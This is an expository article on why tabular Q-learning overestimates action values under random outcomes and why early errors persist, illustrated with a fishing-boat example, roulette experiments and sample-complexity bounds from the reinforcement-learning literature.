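# Overestimation and lasting early errors in value-based reinforcement learning under chance outcomes

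## How an agent learns action values from noisy experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, without being shown the right answer. In value-based methods, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in the long run and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known value-based method and the basis of the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games.

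Chance makes this kind of learning harder. An action can yield high rewards a few times by luck, which raises its estimated value above its true value, and the error can persist for a very long time afterward. Several mechanisms produce such errors, and they are easy to confuse because each can leave the agent with a wrong estimate that dates from its first few tries.

### A fishing boat

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and fixed probabilities for the reward and next state that follow each action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

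In a simple example, an agent runs a small fishing boat. Each morning in harbour, it can do dock work for the day, which pays 3, or sail, which pays nothing in itself. If it sails, the boat reaches the fishing ground with probability 0.8, and a storm ends the day with probability 0.2. At the fishing ground, the agent can fish in near water, which always pays 4, or in deep water, which pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Either choice ends the day. This environment is stochastic because the same action in the same state can give different rewards (deep water) or lead to different next states (sailing).

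A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Comparing policies requires weighing rewards that arrive at different times. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. In the boat example, γ is 0.9. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The horizon hardly matters for the boat, whose day is over in two steps, but it largely determines how hard learning is in tasks that never end.

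The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Under the best possible policy, it is written Q\*(s,a). In the boat example, fishing in deep water is worth 5 on average and fishing in near water is worth 4. Sailing is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 3.6, more than the 3 from dock work, so the best policy is to sail and fish in deep water.

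That calculation is an instance of the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{b}Q^*(s',b)\Big)$$

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and R(s,a,s′) is the average reward for that transition. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the equation has exactly one solution. Putting any table of guesses into the right-hand side produces a new table whose largest error is at most γ times that of the old one. Someone who knew all the probabilities could repeat this step and approach Q\* quickly, but the agent does not know them.

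### The update, by hand

Q-learning replaces the average in the Bellman equation with whatever happened this time. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent changes one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The target is the sum r + γ max Q(s′,b). Each update closes a fraction α, the learning rate, of the gap between the current estimate and the target. Because the target includes the agent's current estimates for the next state, the agent is using one estimate to improve another, which is called bootstrapping.

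Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate for each state-action pair is 1/n, where n is the number of updates to that pair. On two successive days, the boat sails, reaches the fishing ground and fishes deep. The first catch is 10 and the second is 0.

| Day and action | Learning rate | Target | New estimate | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, sail | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
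| Day 1, fish deep | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Day 2, sail | 1/2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Day 2, fish deep | 1/2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The estimate for deep water is now exactly right, but the estimate for sailing is too high. Half of it comes from a target of 9, which the agent computed when its table still listed deep water at 10. Correcting that value later in the day did not change the estimate for sailing, which is one step earlier. The boat has also not yet met a storm. If it reaches the fishing ground again on day 3, the target will be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate will not change.

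*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) explains the values in such a table using a card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top and the starting estimates on the bottom card. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the learning rate of that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written on it, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching, and a player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate. The paper proves that the Q-learning estimates are always the exact optimal values of this game. In the boat's deck, half of all attempts to sail land on the card from day 2, and the only deep-water catch below that card is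 the 10. The estimate of 4.5 is therefore correct for a world built from the agent's own short history. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real world, which is the core of the paper's proof that Q-learning converges.

### Choosing the learning rate

With a learning rate of 1, the new estimate is the latest target. This is the right choice in a deterministic world. If deep water always gives a reward of 5 and there are no storms, the estimate for deep water is 5 after day 1 and the estimate for sailing is 4.5 after day 2. Both are exact and stay that way. Averaging would only do harm, because the old targets are out of date and add no information. With a rate of 1/n, the estimate for sailing would still be 4.05 after ten days and 4.455 after a hundred, because the average would include the first target of 0.

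When outcomes depend on chance, a learning rate of 1 fails because the estimate for deep water keeps jumping between 10 and 0 instead of settling at 5. A small constant rate makes the jumps smaller but doesn't end them. At α = 0.1, the estimate varies around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A rate of 1/n gives the plain average of all catches, whose standard deviation is 0.5 after a hundred catches and continues to shrink. The agent needs to average to cancel out luck, but the average also includes old targets, even those computed from estimates the agent has since corrected. This conflict causes much of the difficulty with lasting early errors.

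### Convergence, and how little it settles

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1 if the agent stores them in a table, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates of each pair satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\alpha_n=\infty,\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\alpha_n^2<\infty .$$

If the learning rates have an infinite sum, the updates can move an estimate any distance, however bad its starting value. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and they would leave exactly half of the starting estimate in place forever. The noise dies out if the squares of the rates have a finite sum, which rules out a constant rate. The linear rate 1/n meets both conditions, as do the polynomial rates 1/n^w with w between 1/2 and 1.

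The learning rates for a state-action pair can sum to infinity only if the agent visits that pair infinitely often, as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out, because a rate is added only at each visit. Occasional random actions do not always ensure infinitely many visits. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers epsilon-greedy agents, which usually choose the action with the highest estimate and otherwise act at random. If some group of states can trap such an agent, it visits everything outside the trap only finitely often. If one storm in a hundred sank the boat for good, no choice of learning rates would correct the estimates for the harbour. Watkins and Dayan conceded that their condition on visits was strong, but they argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

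The convergence theorem describes the limit of infinite experience and doesn't bound the error after any finite number of updates. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt ran Q-learning on a simulated roulette table with 170 different one-dollar bets and the option of walking away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. The best policy is to walk away at the next opportunity, so the true value of such a bet is about −0.05 dollars. The learning rate was 1/n, the discount factor was 0.95, and every action was updated in every round. After 100,000 rounds, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between 22.63 and 22.67 dollars and were barely changing, even though the setting met the conditions for convergence throughout.

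Van Hasselt's experiment used synchronous updating, in which every state-action pair receives one fresh sample and one update per round. A simulator can do this, but a real agent cannot, because it is in only one state at a time. Theorists like this setting because exploration plays no part in it, so any error must come from the update.

To compare methods after finite experience, researchers use sample complexity, the number of samples an algorithm needs to bring its error below a chosen level ε with high probability. For synchronous Q-learning with well-chosen learning rates, Chen, Chi and colleagues give a number of samples that suffices. Apart from logarithmic factors, it grows in proportion to

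$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. By this formula, halving the tolerated error takes four times the samples, and doubling the effective horizon takes sixteen times. A poor choice of rates is far more costly. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, showed that the time to converge can grow exponentially with the effective horizon under the linear rate 1/n, while under polynomial rates it grows only polynomially. Both schedules satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem.

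### Too high compared with what?

Overestimation means that an action's estimated value is higher than its true value. The true value can mean either Q\*, the action's value under the best policy, or its value under the agent's current greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state.

In the boat example, suppose that deep water has yielded 10 on only three of ten tries, so the agent values it at 3. The agent correctly values near water at 4, and it values sailing at 3.2. Its greedy policy is therefore to sail and fish near the shore. Sailing under that policy is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.88, so the estimate of 3.2 overestimates the value of sailing under the current policy but underestimates Q\*, which is 3.6. The overestimate leads the agent to turn down dock work worth 3 for a trip worth 2.88 under this policy.

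Watkins and Dayan noted that early in learning the estimates may not match the policy they imply. No policy can do better than Q\*, so an estimate above Q\* is also above the value of the current policy, but an estimate can exceed the current policy's value without exceeding Q\*. One can measure the current policy's value by running it and adding up the discounted rewards, whereas finding Q\* requires solving the whole problem. Van Hasselt's roulette values were too high even compared with Q\*.

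### What a lucky start can mean

Lucky early rewards can inflate a target because the target uses the highest estimated value. Suppose the fishing ground has twenty deep spots, each of which gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent tries each spot once. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest is almost certain to be 10, so the agent will almost certainly use 10 in the target for sailing, even though each spot's expected reward is 5. This maximization bias arises whenever the agent takes the highest of several noisy estimates, whether early or late in learning. A remedy has to change how the agent values the option it picks. Double Q-learning, for example, uses separate data to estimate that value.

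An early error can also fade slowly when no maximum is involved, such as when the agent has only one action in each state. Under the rate 1/n, every target keeps an equal share of the estimate, so the target of 9 from day 2 still makes up a hundredth of it after a hundred sailings. The remedies for this are different learning rates, or an update that compensates for outdated targets, as in speedy Q-learning.

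Finally, early results affect which actions the agent tries later. If the first deep-water catch is 0 and the first near-water catch is 4, an agent that always follows its highest estimate will never fish deep again. Its deep-water estimate will stay at 0 because the agent updates an estimate only after trying that action. A better learning rate or a second set of estimates would not change this, so the agent has to explore.

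Early commitment, which is not a standard technical term, refers here to the lasting influence of early outcomes on later estimates and choices. An inflated estimate leads the agent to repeat an action, the repeated visits provide evidence against the estimate, and the learning rate determines how quickly that evidence changes it. In roulette with synchronous updating, the agent's choices have no effect on learning because every bet gets a fresh spin in every round, yet the estimates were still far too high. When van Hasselt changed the learning rate from 1/n to 1/n^0.8 and kept the same maximum in the target, the estimated values after 100,000 rounds fell from over 22 dollars to about 9.60. Slow averaging therefore accounted for much of the error at that point, but the agent still valued every bet far above walking away under the faster schedule.

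## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high, and how the error spreads

Part of the error in van Hasselt's roulette experiment comes from the maximum in the target, not from the learning rate. This part would arise even if every entry in the agent's table were right on average.

### Right on average, too high at the top

Suppose a state has m actions with true values q(1), …, q(m), and the agent has an estimate Q(a) of each q(a). The estimates depend on chance, so they would differ each time the agent started over with fresh experience. Let E[·] be the average over many such runs, and suppose that every estimate is unbiased, so that E[Q(a)] = q(a).

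In any single run, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of any particular action a. That remains true after averaging over the runs, so the average highest estimate is at least q(a). Since this holds for every action, it holds for the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b Q(b)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(a)]\;=\;\max_a q(a).$$

The maximum of several numbers is a convex function, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function's value at the average. The average of the highest estimate is therefore at least as high as the highest of the actions' average estimates. The two are equal only if the same action has the highest estimate in every run. If another action sometimes has the highest estimate by luck, the average of the highest estimate is larger,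 and the difference is the maximization bias.

Suppose the agent in the previous section's fishing boat example has fished once in each place. Near water always pays 4, and deep water pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. The higher estimate is therefore 10 in half of all runs and 4 in the other half. It averages 7, although the better action is worth only 5. Neither estimate is biased on its own, so the bias of 2 comes entirely from picking the higher one.

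On average, the agent overestimates the value of its own choice by even more. After a catch of 10 it chooses deep water, worth 5, and after a catch of 0 it chooses near water, worth 4. Its choice is worth 4.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than it estimates. This gap measures overestimation against the value of the agent's current greedy policy, while the bias of 2 measures it against Q\*. On average the gap can't be smaller than the bias, because no choice is worth more than the best one.

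### The same error in auctions and boardrooms

Economists know this effect from auctions as the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for the same tract, the one with the highest estimate of the oil tends to win and pay too much, even if the estimates are right on average. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same problem for a decision-maker without rivals and named it the optimizer's curse. A firm that ranks its projects by estimated value and takes the top one should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting each estimate towards the value one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates.

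Van Hasselt connected this work to Q-learning, which ranks actions in the same way each time it computes a target. The consequences are worse for a Q-learning agent than for a firm. An inflated estimate harms the firm once, when it picks the project, but the agent also uses the inflated estimate to estimate the value of the previous state, so the error spreads to further estimates.

### How large the excess is

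The bias depends on how many actions there are and how noisy their estimates are. The simplest case has m actions with the same true value and independent errors. The highest error is below some number x only if all m errors are below x, so its probability distribution is the product of the individual ones. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error has these averages:

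| Number of actions | Average highest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With two actions, the higher error equals the mean of the two errors plus half the distance between them. The mean is zero on average and the distance averages 2/√π, so the higher error averages 1/√π, or 0.56, as in the table. The table's values scale in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors, so doubling the noise doubles the bias, whereas going from 10 actions to 100 raises it by less than two thirds.

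The first to investigate this bias in Q-learning were Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Many researchers had failed when they combined reinforcement learning with function approximation, which replaces the table by a formula or a neural network that generalizes across states. Thrun and Schwartz identified systematic overestimation as a prime source of these failures. Their best-known result is for errors that are uniformly distributed between −e and e. The highest of m independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages m/(m+1). Stretching that range to run from −e to e turns this average into e(m−1)/(m+1), and discounting by one step gives the expected excess in each target:

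$$\gamma\, e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

With ten actions, e = 1 and γ = 0.95, the formula gives an average excess of 0.78. It is exact if all the actions have the same true value. If some are clearly worse than others, they seldom have the highest estimate, and the excess is smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) therefore cites the formula as an upper limit.

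They added a lower limit that requires no assumption about how the errors arise. It applies to a state in which every action has the same optimal value V\*. The errors of the m estimates, with m at least 2, must add up to zero, and their average square must be some C greater than zero. In other words, the estimates are right on the whole but not all correct. Then

$$\max_a Q(a)\;\ge\;V^*+\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

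The inequality holds for every table that meets the conditions, not just on average. The errors can depend on one another and needn't be random.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose every error is below the limit, and let n be the number of positive errors. Since the errors add up to zero and are not all zero, n is at least 1 and at most m−1. The positive errors add up to less than n times the limit, and so do the sizes of the negative errors. The squares of the positive errors therefore add up to less than nC/(m−1). The squares of the negative errors add up to at most the square of their sum, which is less than n²C/(m−1). All the squares together then add up to less than (n + n²)C/(m−1), which is at most mC. This contradicts the assumption that they add up to exactly mC.

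The limit cannot be raised, because some tables reach it exactly. With ten actions and C = 1, the limit is 1/3. A table reaches it when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3. Such lopsided tables also explain why the limit falls as m grows, even though the typical bias rises. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the falling limit an artifact of looking at the most favourable case.

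### From a noisy table to a biased target

The bias comes from errors in the table, not from the random next state. Suppose the boat's table lists deep water at 10 and near water at 4, and the agent keeps these two numbers fixed while it sails repeatedly. The target for sailing is 9 when the boat reaches the fishing ground, which has a probability of 0.8, and 0 when a storm ends the day. It averages 7.2, exactly what the Bellman equation would give if the best action at the fishing ground were worth 10. This average is too high only because the 10 in the table is too high. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, state the general rule that, for any fixed table, the sampled target is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman equation's right-hand side.

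But the table itself varies with the agent's luck. After one catch in each place, the highest estimate is 10 in some runs and 4 in others. It averages 7, so the average target for sailing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 7 = 5.04, while the true value is 3.6. Van Hasselt pointed out that the relevant expectation is over repetitions of the whole experiment, whereas researchers in reinforcement learning usually average over the next state.

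Noise biases the target only when the agent takes a maximum over noisy estimates. If deep water were the only action at the fishing ground, its estimate would still be 10 or 0 with equal probability, but the average target would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6, and the errors would cancel out over many runs.

### How the error travels backwards

The bias of 2 at the fishing ground adds 1.44 to the average target for sailing. If the harbour were the next state of some earlier action, the agent would take another maximum there, over dock work and a sailing estimate already too high. Each step backwards passes on the inherited error, reduced by the factor γ, and can add a new excess. The boat's day has only two steps, so the process soon ends.

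In a task that returns to the same states, the error comes back to where it started. Suppose every backup, meaning every use of a later estimate to update an earlier one, adds the same excess b. After k backups, the total is

$$b\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}),$$

which approaches b/(1−γ). With the 0.78 from Thrun and Schwartz's formula and γ = 0.95, the total is about 6.2 after ten backups and 14.3 after fifty, and it approaches 15.5. No single estimation error in this example was larger than 1.

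The figure of 15.5 is an upper limit. It applies if the noise stays at full strength, all the actions are equally good in every state along the way, and the loop never ends. In practice, the noise usually shrinks as the agent gathers data.

In roulette, a one-dollar bet on a single number has a standard deviation of about 5.76 dollars per spin. After 100,000 spins, the standard deviation of the average is about 2 cents. Even if all 170 bets were this noisy, their highest error would average only about 5 cents, and a loop with γ = 0.95 could multiply that to about a dollar. Yet Q-learning with the learning rate 1/n valued the bets at more than 22 dollars. Most of that excess must come from much earlier rounds, when each estimate rested on a few spins, and the slowly falling learning rate preserved it.

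### When more data removes the excess

In a table, every state-action pair has its own entry, and more samples of that pair make the entry more accurate. At the fishing ground, the bias shrinks quickly if the agent averages its catches:

| Catches in each place | Average highest estimate | Excess over the true 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.24 | 0.24 |
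| 100 | 5.004 | 0.004 |

The excess almost vanishes because deep water is better than near water. After a hundred catches, bad luck rarely pushes the deep-water average below near water's 4, so the agent nearly always picks the same action. The excess takes far longer to shrink when actions are equally good. With twenty deep spots that are all worth 5, the highest average is still about 0.93 too high after a hundred catches in each spot, and about 0.09 too high after ten thousand. The bias here shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. It does the least harm at the fishing ground, because any of the twenty spots is as good as the others, but it causes damage in the harbour, where the agent compares the inflated value of a trip with the value of dock work.

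With function approximation, more data doesn't necessarily make errors smaller. A formula or network with too few parameters can't match the true values everywhere, however many samples are used to fit it. One with many parameters can match the values in its training data and still be far off between them.

Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated both problems without any randomness. In their task, each state was a single number, and all ten actions had the same true value in any given state. That value followed a smooth curve over the states. For each action, the researchers fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at the whole numbers from −6 to 6, leaving out two neighbouring numbers, a different pair for each action. The ten fitted curves therefore differed even though the true ones were identical, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state.

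A degree-6 polynomial was not flexible enough to pass through all the sampled points. A degree-9 polynomial was, but it strayed further from the true values between those points, and the overestimation got worse. The sampled values were already exact, so collecting them again would not have helped either fit. Better coverage of the states would help the degree-9 fit, but a learning agent rarely has data from everywhere.

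Overestimation can harm the agent's choices only if some estimates are inflated more than others, because a uniform error would leave the ranking of the actions, and therefore the policy, unchanged. Bootstrapping makes a uniform error unlikely, since states differ in how many actions they have, how noisy those actions are and what they lead to. Thrun and Schwartz gave examples in which the agent permanently settled on a worse policy.

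High estimates can also be useful, and many exploration methods deliberately raise the estimates of actions whose values are uncertain. Van Hasselt and colleagues caution against confusing these exploration bonuses with overestimation. A bonus draws the agent towards uncertain actions, whereas overestimation appears only after an update, when the agent treats the inflated value as established.

### Lured to the left

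Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* contains an example in which the bias changes what the agent does. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore has an expected return of −0.1 whatever the agent does in B, so the agent should always go right.

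Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them once. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the ten rewards was positive. The highest reward averages −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44 and enters the target for going left. Since going right is worth exactly 0, the agent soon prefers left.

Further visits to B correct the error only slowly. When the agent repeats the luckiest action, it probably gets a lower reward, and that estimate falls. The action with the next-best luck then has the highest estimate, so several actions in turn may have to return lower rewards before left looks worse than right. If the agent spread its attempts evenly and averaged the rewards, the highest estimate in B would stay above zero on average until it had tried each action about 237 times, which would take nearly 2,400 visits to B.

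Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, simulated a variant with eight states in place of B. Each state offers only two actions, one that ends the episode and one that returns to the start, and both have the same distribution of rewards as in the textbook. The agent used epsilon-greedy exploration, taking a random action 10% of the time. After each of 200 episodes, the researchers counted how many of 1,000 runs had a higher estimate for left. In the early episodes, Q-learning favoured left in a large share of the runs, whereas double Q-learning avoided the problem. Two actions per state are enough to cause this error, because the higher of two first rewards averages −0.1 + 0.56 = 0.46.

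### What a second, identical action costs

Small examples show that the bias exists but not how much it slows learning in general. Li and colleagues answered that question for synchronous updating. They compared problems with one action per state to problems with two or more. With one action, there is nothing to maximize over, and Q-learning merely estimates the value of the only possible policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs to bring every error below ε grows in proportion to

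$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with one action,}\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with two or more.}$$

The second formula is the one from the previous section, for S states and A actions. Its extra factor of 1/(1−γ) means a hundred times as many samples at γ = 0.99. If an agent instead estimates the transition probabilities first and then solves the Bellman equation for the estimated model, the number of samples it needs grows only with the third power of 1/(1−γ), even with many actions. The fourth power is therefore a weakness of the Q-learning update and not a result of having a choice of actions.

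A formula for how many samples suffice can be too pessimistic, so Li and colleagues also constructed a problem on which Q-learning really is this slow. It has four states and at most two actions:

| State | Actions | What happens each round | True value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One | Pays 0 and stays forever | 0 |
| 1 | Two identical ones | Pays 1, then stays with probability p or falls to state 0 | 15 |
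| 2 | One | The same as in state 1 | 15 |
| 3 | One | Pays 1 and stays forever | 20 |

The probability p is (4γ−1)/(3γ), or about 0.98 when γ is 0.95. States 1 and 2 differ only in that state 1 offers the same action twice. The duplicate doesn't change the rewards or the true values, so any systematic difference between the two states' estimates must come from taking the maximum. Because every policy is optimal, overestimation is the same whether it is measured against Q\* or against the value of the current greedy policy.

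The proof has to rule out every learning rate within two families, constant rates and rescaled linear ones. For constant rates, Chen and colleagues use state 2 to rule out the extremes. If the rate is very small, the estimate for state 2 is still far below 15 at the end, because it started at 0. If the rate is large, the estimate keeps fluctuating. They use state 1 for the rates in between, where Q-learning works best.

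To separate the bias from the effect of starting at 0, Chen and colleagues consider a learner that begins with the correct values. Let Δ_t be the higher of the errors of the two identical actions after t rounds, and let η be the learning rate. Then

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\eta(1-\eta)^{t-k}\,\gamma p\,\Delta_{k-1}+\xi_t .$$

The sum is the error that the estimates carry over from earlier rounds through bootstrapping, and ξ_t is new noise. Each action has its own weighted sum of chance outcomes, which may include more or fewer stays than expected, and ξ_t is the higher of the two actions' sums. Each of these sums averages zero, so ξ_t would too if there were only one action, but the higher of the two averages more than zero. After T rounds, its average is at least of order 1/((1−γ)√T), up to a logarithmic factor.

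State 1 usually leads back to itself, so this small excess feeds back into the state's own estimate. This feedback multiplies the excess by 1/(1−γp), which is three quarters of the effective horizon, and the final error is of the order of 1/((1−γ)²√T). Bringing that error below ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which accounts for the fourth power in the formula.

The third power for a single action arises because noise that averages zero partly cancels out as it goes round the loop. The sum of independent errors of similar size grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred of them add up to about ten times one error, whereas a hundred errors that all lean upwards add up to a hundred times one. With an effective horizon of 100, the second action therefore makes the final error about ten times as large, and reducing an error tenfold takes a hundred times the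 samples.

Li and colleagues' result describes the worst case. It requires a discount factor of at least 3/4 and does not cover learning rates outside the two families. In a problem where one action is clearly better, the bias can fade much sooner, as it does at the fishing ground. However, one can extend the construction to larger problems by giving state 1 more identical actions and making many copies of the four states.

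### Why high errors outlast low ones

Overestimates affect the target more than underestimates do, because the maximum is likely to select an estimate that is too high. When an action's estimate is too low, another action can take its place in the target and limit the error.

Chen and colleagues make this precise by imagining a second learner that gets the same samples as Q-learning. Instead of taking the maximum in the next state, it always uses its estimate for an action that is truly optimal there. Its estimates can't rise above those of Q-learning, because a maximum is never lower than any of the numbers it is taken over. Q-learning therefore can't underestimate Q\* by more than the second learner does. Since the second learner never maximizes, it makes only the milder, single-action errors. The resulting limit on how far Q-learning can underestimate Q\* is smaller than the limit on overestimation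 by a factor of the square root of the effective horizon, which is ten at γ = 0.99.

*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate upper bounds on the positive and negative errors over time, for a constant learning rate and state-action pairs drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The bound on the negative errors shrinks at a rate set by a single optimal policy. The bound on the positive errors has to allow for switches among all policies, including bad ones, because a suboptimal action can supply the maximum whenever its estimate is too high. It can therefore shrink more slowly than the negative bound, but never faster. Both bounds level off above zero because a constant learning rate never averages out all the noise.

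Lee illustrates the difference with a world that has one state and two actions. Neither action gives a reward and both lead back to the same state, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.05. The first action's estimate starts at −20 and receives 90% of the updates, while the second's starts at +1 and receives 10%. If there is no noise and each estimate moves by its average update, the first estimate rises above zero after 69 steps. By then, the second has fallen by only about 3%.

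The second action has the highest estimate throughout. Its target is 0.9 times its current estimate, so each update removes very little of the error. The first action has the same positive target, which raises its estimate quickly and then makes it too high. That estimate ends up at about 0.91 times the second action's, so the positive error has spread to an action that was never overestimated before. Lee found the same pattern in a simulation with random updates.

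The uneven sampling exaggerates the contrast. If each action received half of the updates, the positive error would fade about a tenth as fast as the initial negative one, instead of a ninetieth as fast. Lee's two bounds would then shrink at the same rate, although the actual errors would still behave very differently.

Comparing the bounds is therefore an imperfect guide to the errors, and Lee cautions that a gap between two upper bounds need not appear in every run. He also does not prove that the average error of Q-learning is positive. He did find the expected pattern in Sutton and Barto's example. Measured relative to their starting size and averaged over ten runs, the positive errors stayed larger for longer than the negative ones.

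## Why an early error takes so long to unlearn

In Lee's example, an overestimated action keeps its high value because the agent seldom updates it and because its target is almost as high as the estimate. A target this close to the estimate can greatly delay recovery even without noise, uneven sampling or a choice of actions. Even-Dar and Mansour isolated this effect in a problem small enough that one can calculate the error after every update.

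### A world without rewards

The problem has one state and one action, which pays nothing and leads back to the same state. The action is therefore worth 0. Since there is only one policy, this is its value under the best policy and under the agent's current policy alike. The agent starts with an estimate of 1, and every target is γ times its current estimate. The update becomes

$$Q_t=(1-\alpha_t)Q_{t-1}+\alpha_t\gamma Q_{t-1}=\big(1-(1-\gamma)\alpha_t\big)Q_{t-1}.$$

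Because the true value is 0, the estimate is also the error. With the linear rate 1/t, it is

$$Q_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{k}\Big)\approx \exp\Big(-(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac1k\Big)\approx t^{-(1-\gamma)}.$$

The first approximation holds because 1 − x is close to e^(−x) for small x, and the second because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like the natural logarithm of t. The exact error is slightly smaller than the approximation. As t increases, it approaches 0.94 times the approximate value for γ = 0.9 and 0.97 times for γ = 0.95.

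| Updates | Error at γ = 0.9 | Error at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

To halve the error, the agent must multiply the number of updates by 2^(1/(1−γ)). That factor is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.05 million at γ = 0.95. An agent with γ = 0.9 reduces the error to 0.74 in ten updates but needs about 10,000 to reach 0.37. With a learning rate of 1, this agent's error would be γ^t and would halve about every seven updates.

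The error lasts because the target contains it too. When the agent averages deep-water catches, each target is a fresh catch, so after t catches the first one makes up only 1/t of the estimate. In the world without rewards, the whole estimate is error, and the target at γ = 0.9 is nine tenths of that estimate. The gap between them is a tenth of the error, and update t closes 1/t of that gap. Between update t and update 2t, the learning rates add up to about 0.69, so each doubling of experience removes about 7% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes ten doublings.

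Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, found the same exponent in a general setting, with chance outcomes and many states. He assumed that state-action pairs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and he let R be the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. For discount factors above one half, the error in the long run is at most of the order of

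$$\frac{1}{t^{R(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Noise in a plain average fades roughly as 1/√t. Since R is at most 1, the exponent here is always below one half, so the inherited error determines the guaranteed rate of convergence. Uneven sampling greatly weakens the guarantee. If the rarest pair is sampled a tenth as often as the most common one, the exponent at γ = 0.9 drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The formula is an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster.

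### What a faster schedule gains

Even-Dar and Mansour's example also gives a lower bound. Under the linear rate, bringing the error below ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(1/(1−γ)) updates, or around 10^20 for an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.9. The exponential dependence on the effective horizon is therefore a property of the linear rate, not a weakness of the proofs.

They also derived upper bounds for synchronous updating with S states and A actions. Without logarithmic factors, Li and colleagues list them as

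$$2^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}\,\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for the linear rate},$$

$$SA\left[\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/w}+\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-w)}\right]\quad\text{for the rate } 1/t^{w}.$$

The simplified formula for the linear rate understates how long it takes to reach high accuracy. In the one-state example, the exponent on 1/ε equals the effective horizon, so at γ = 0.9 it is 10 rather than 2.

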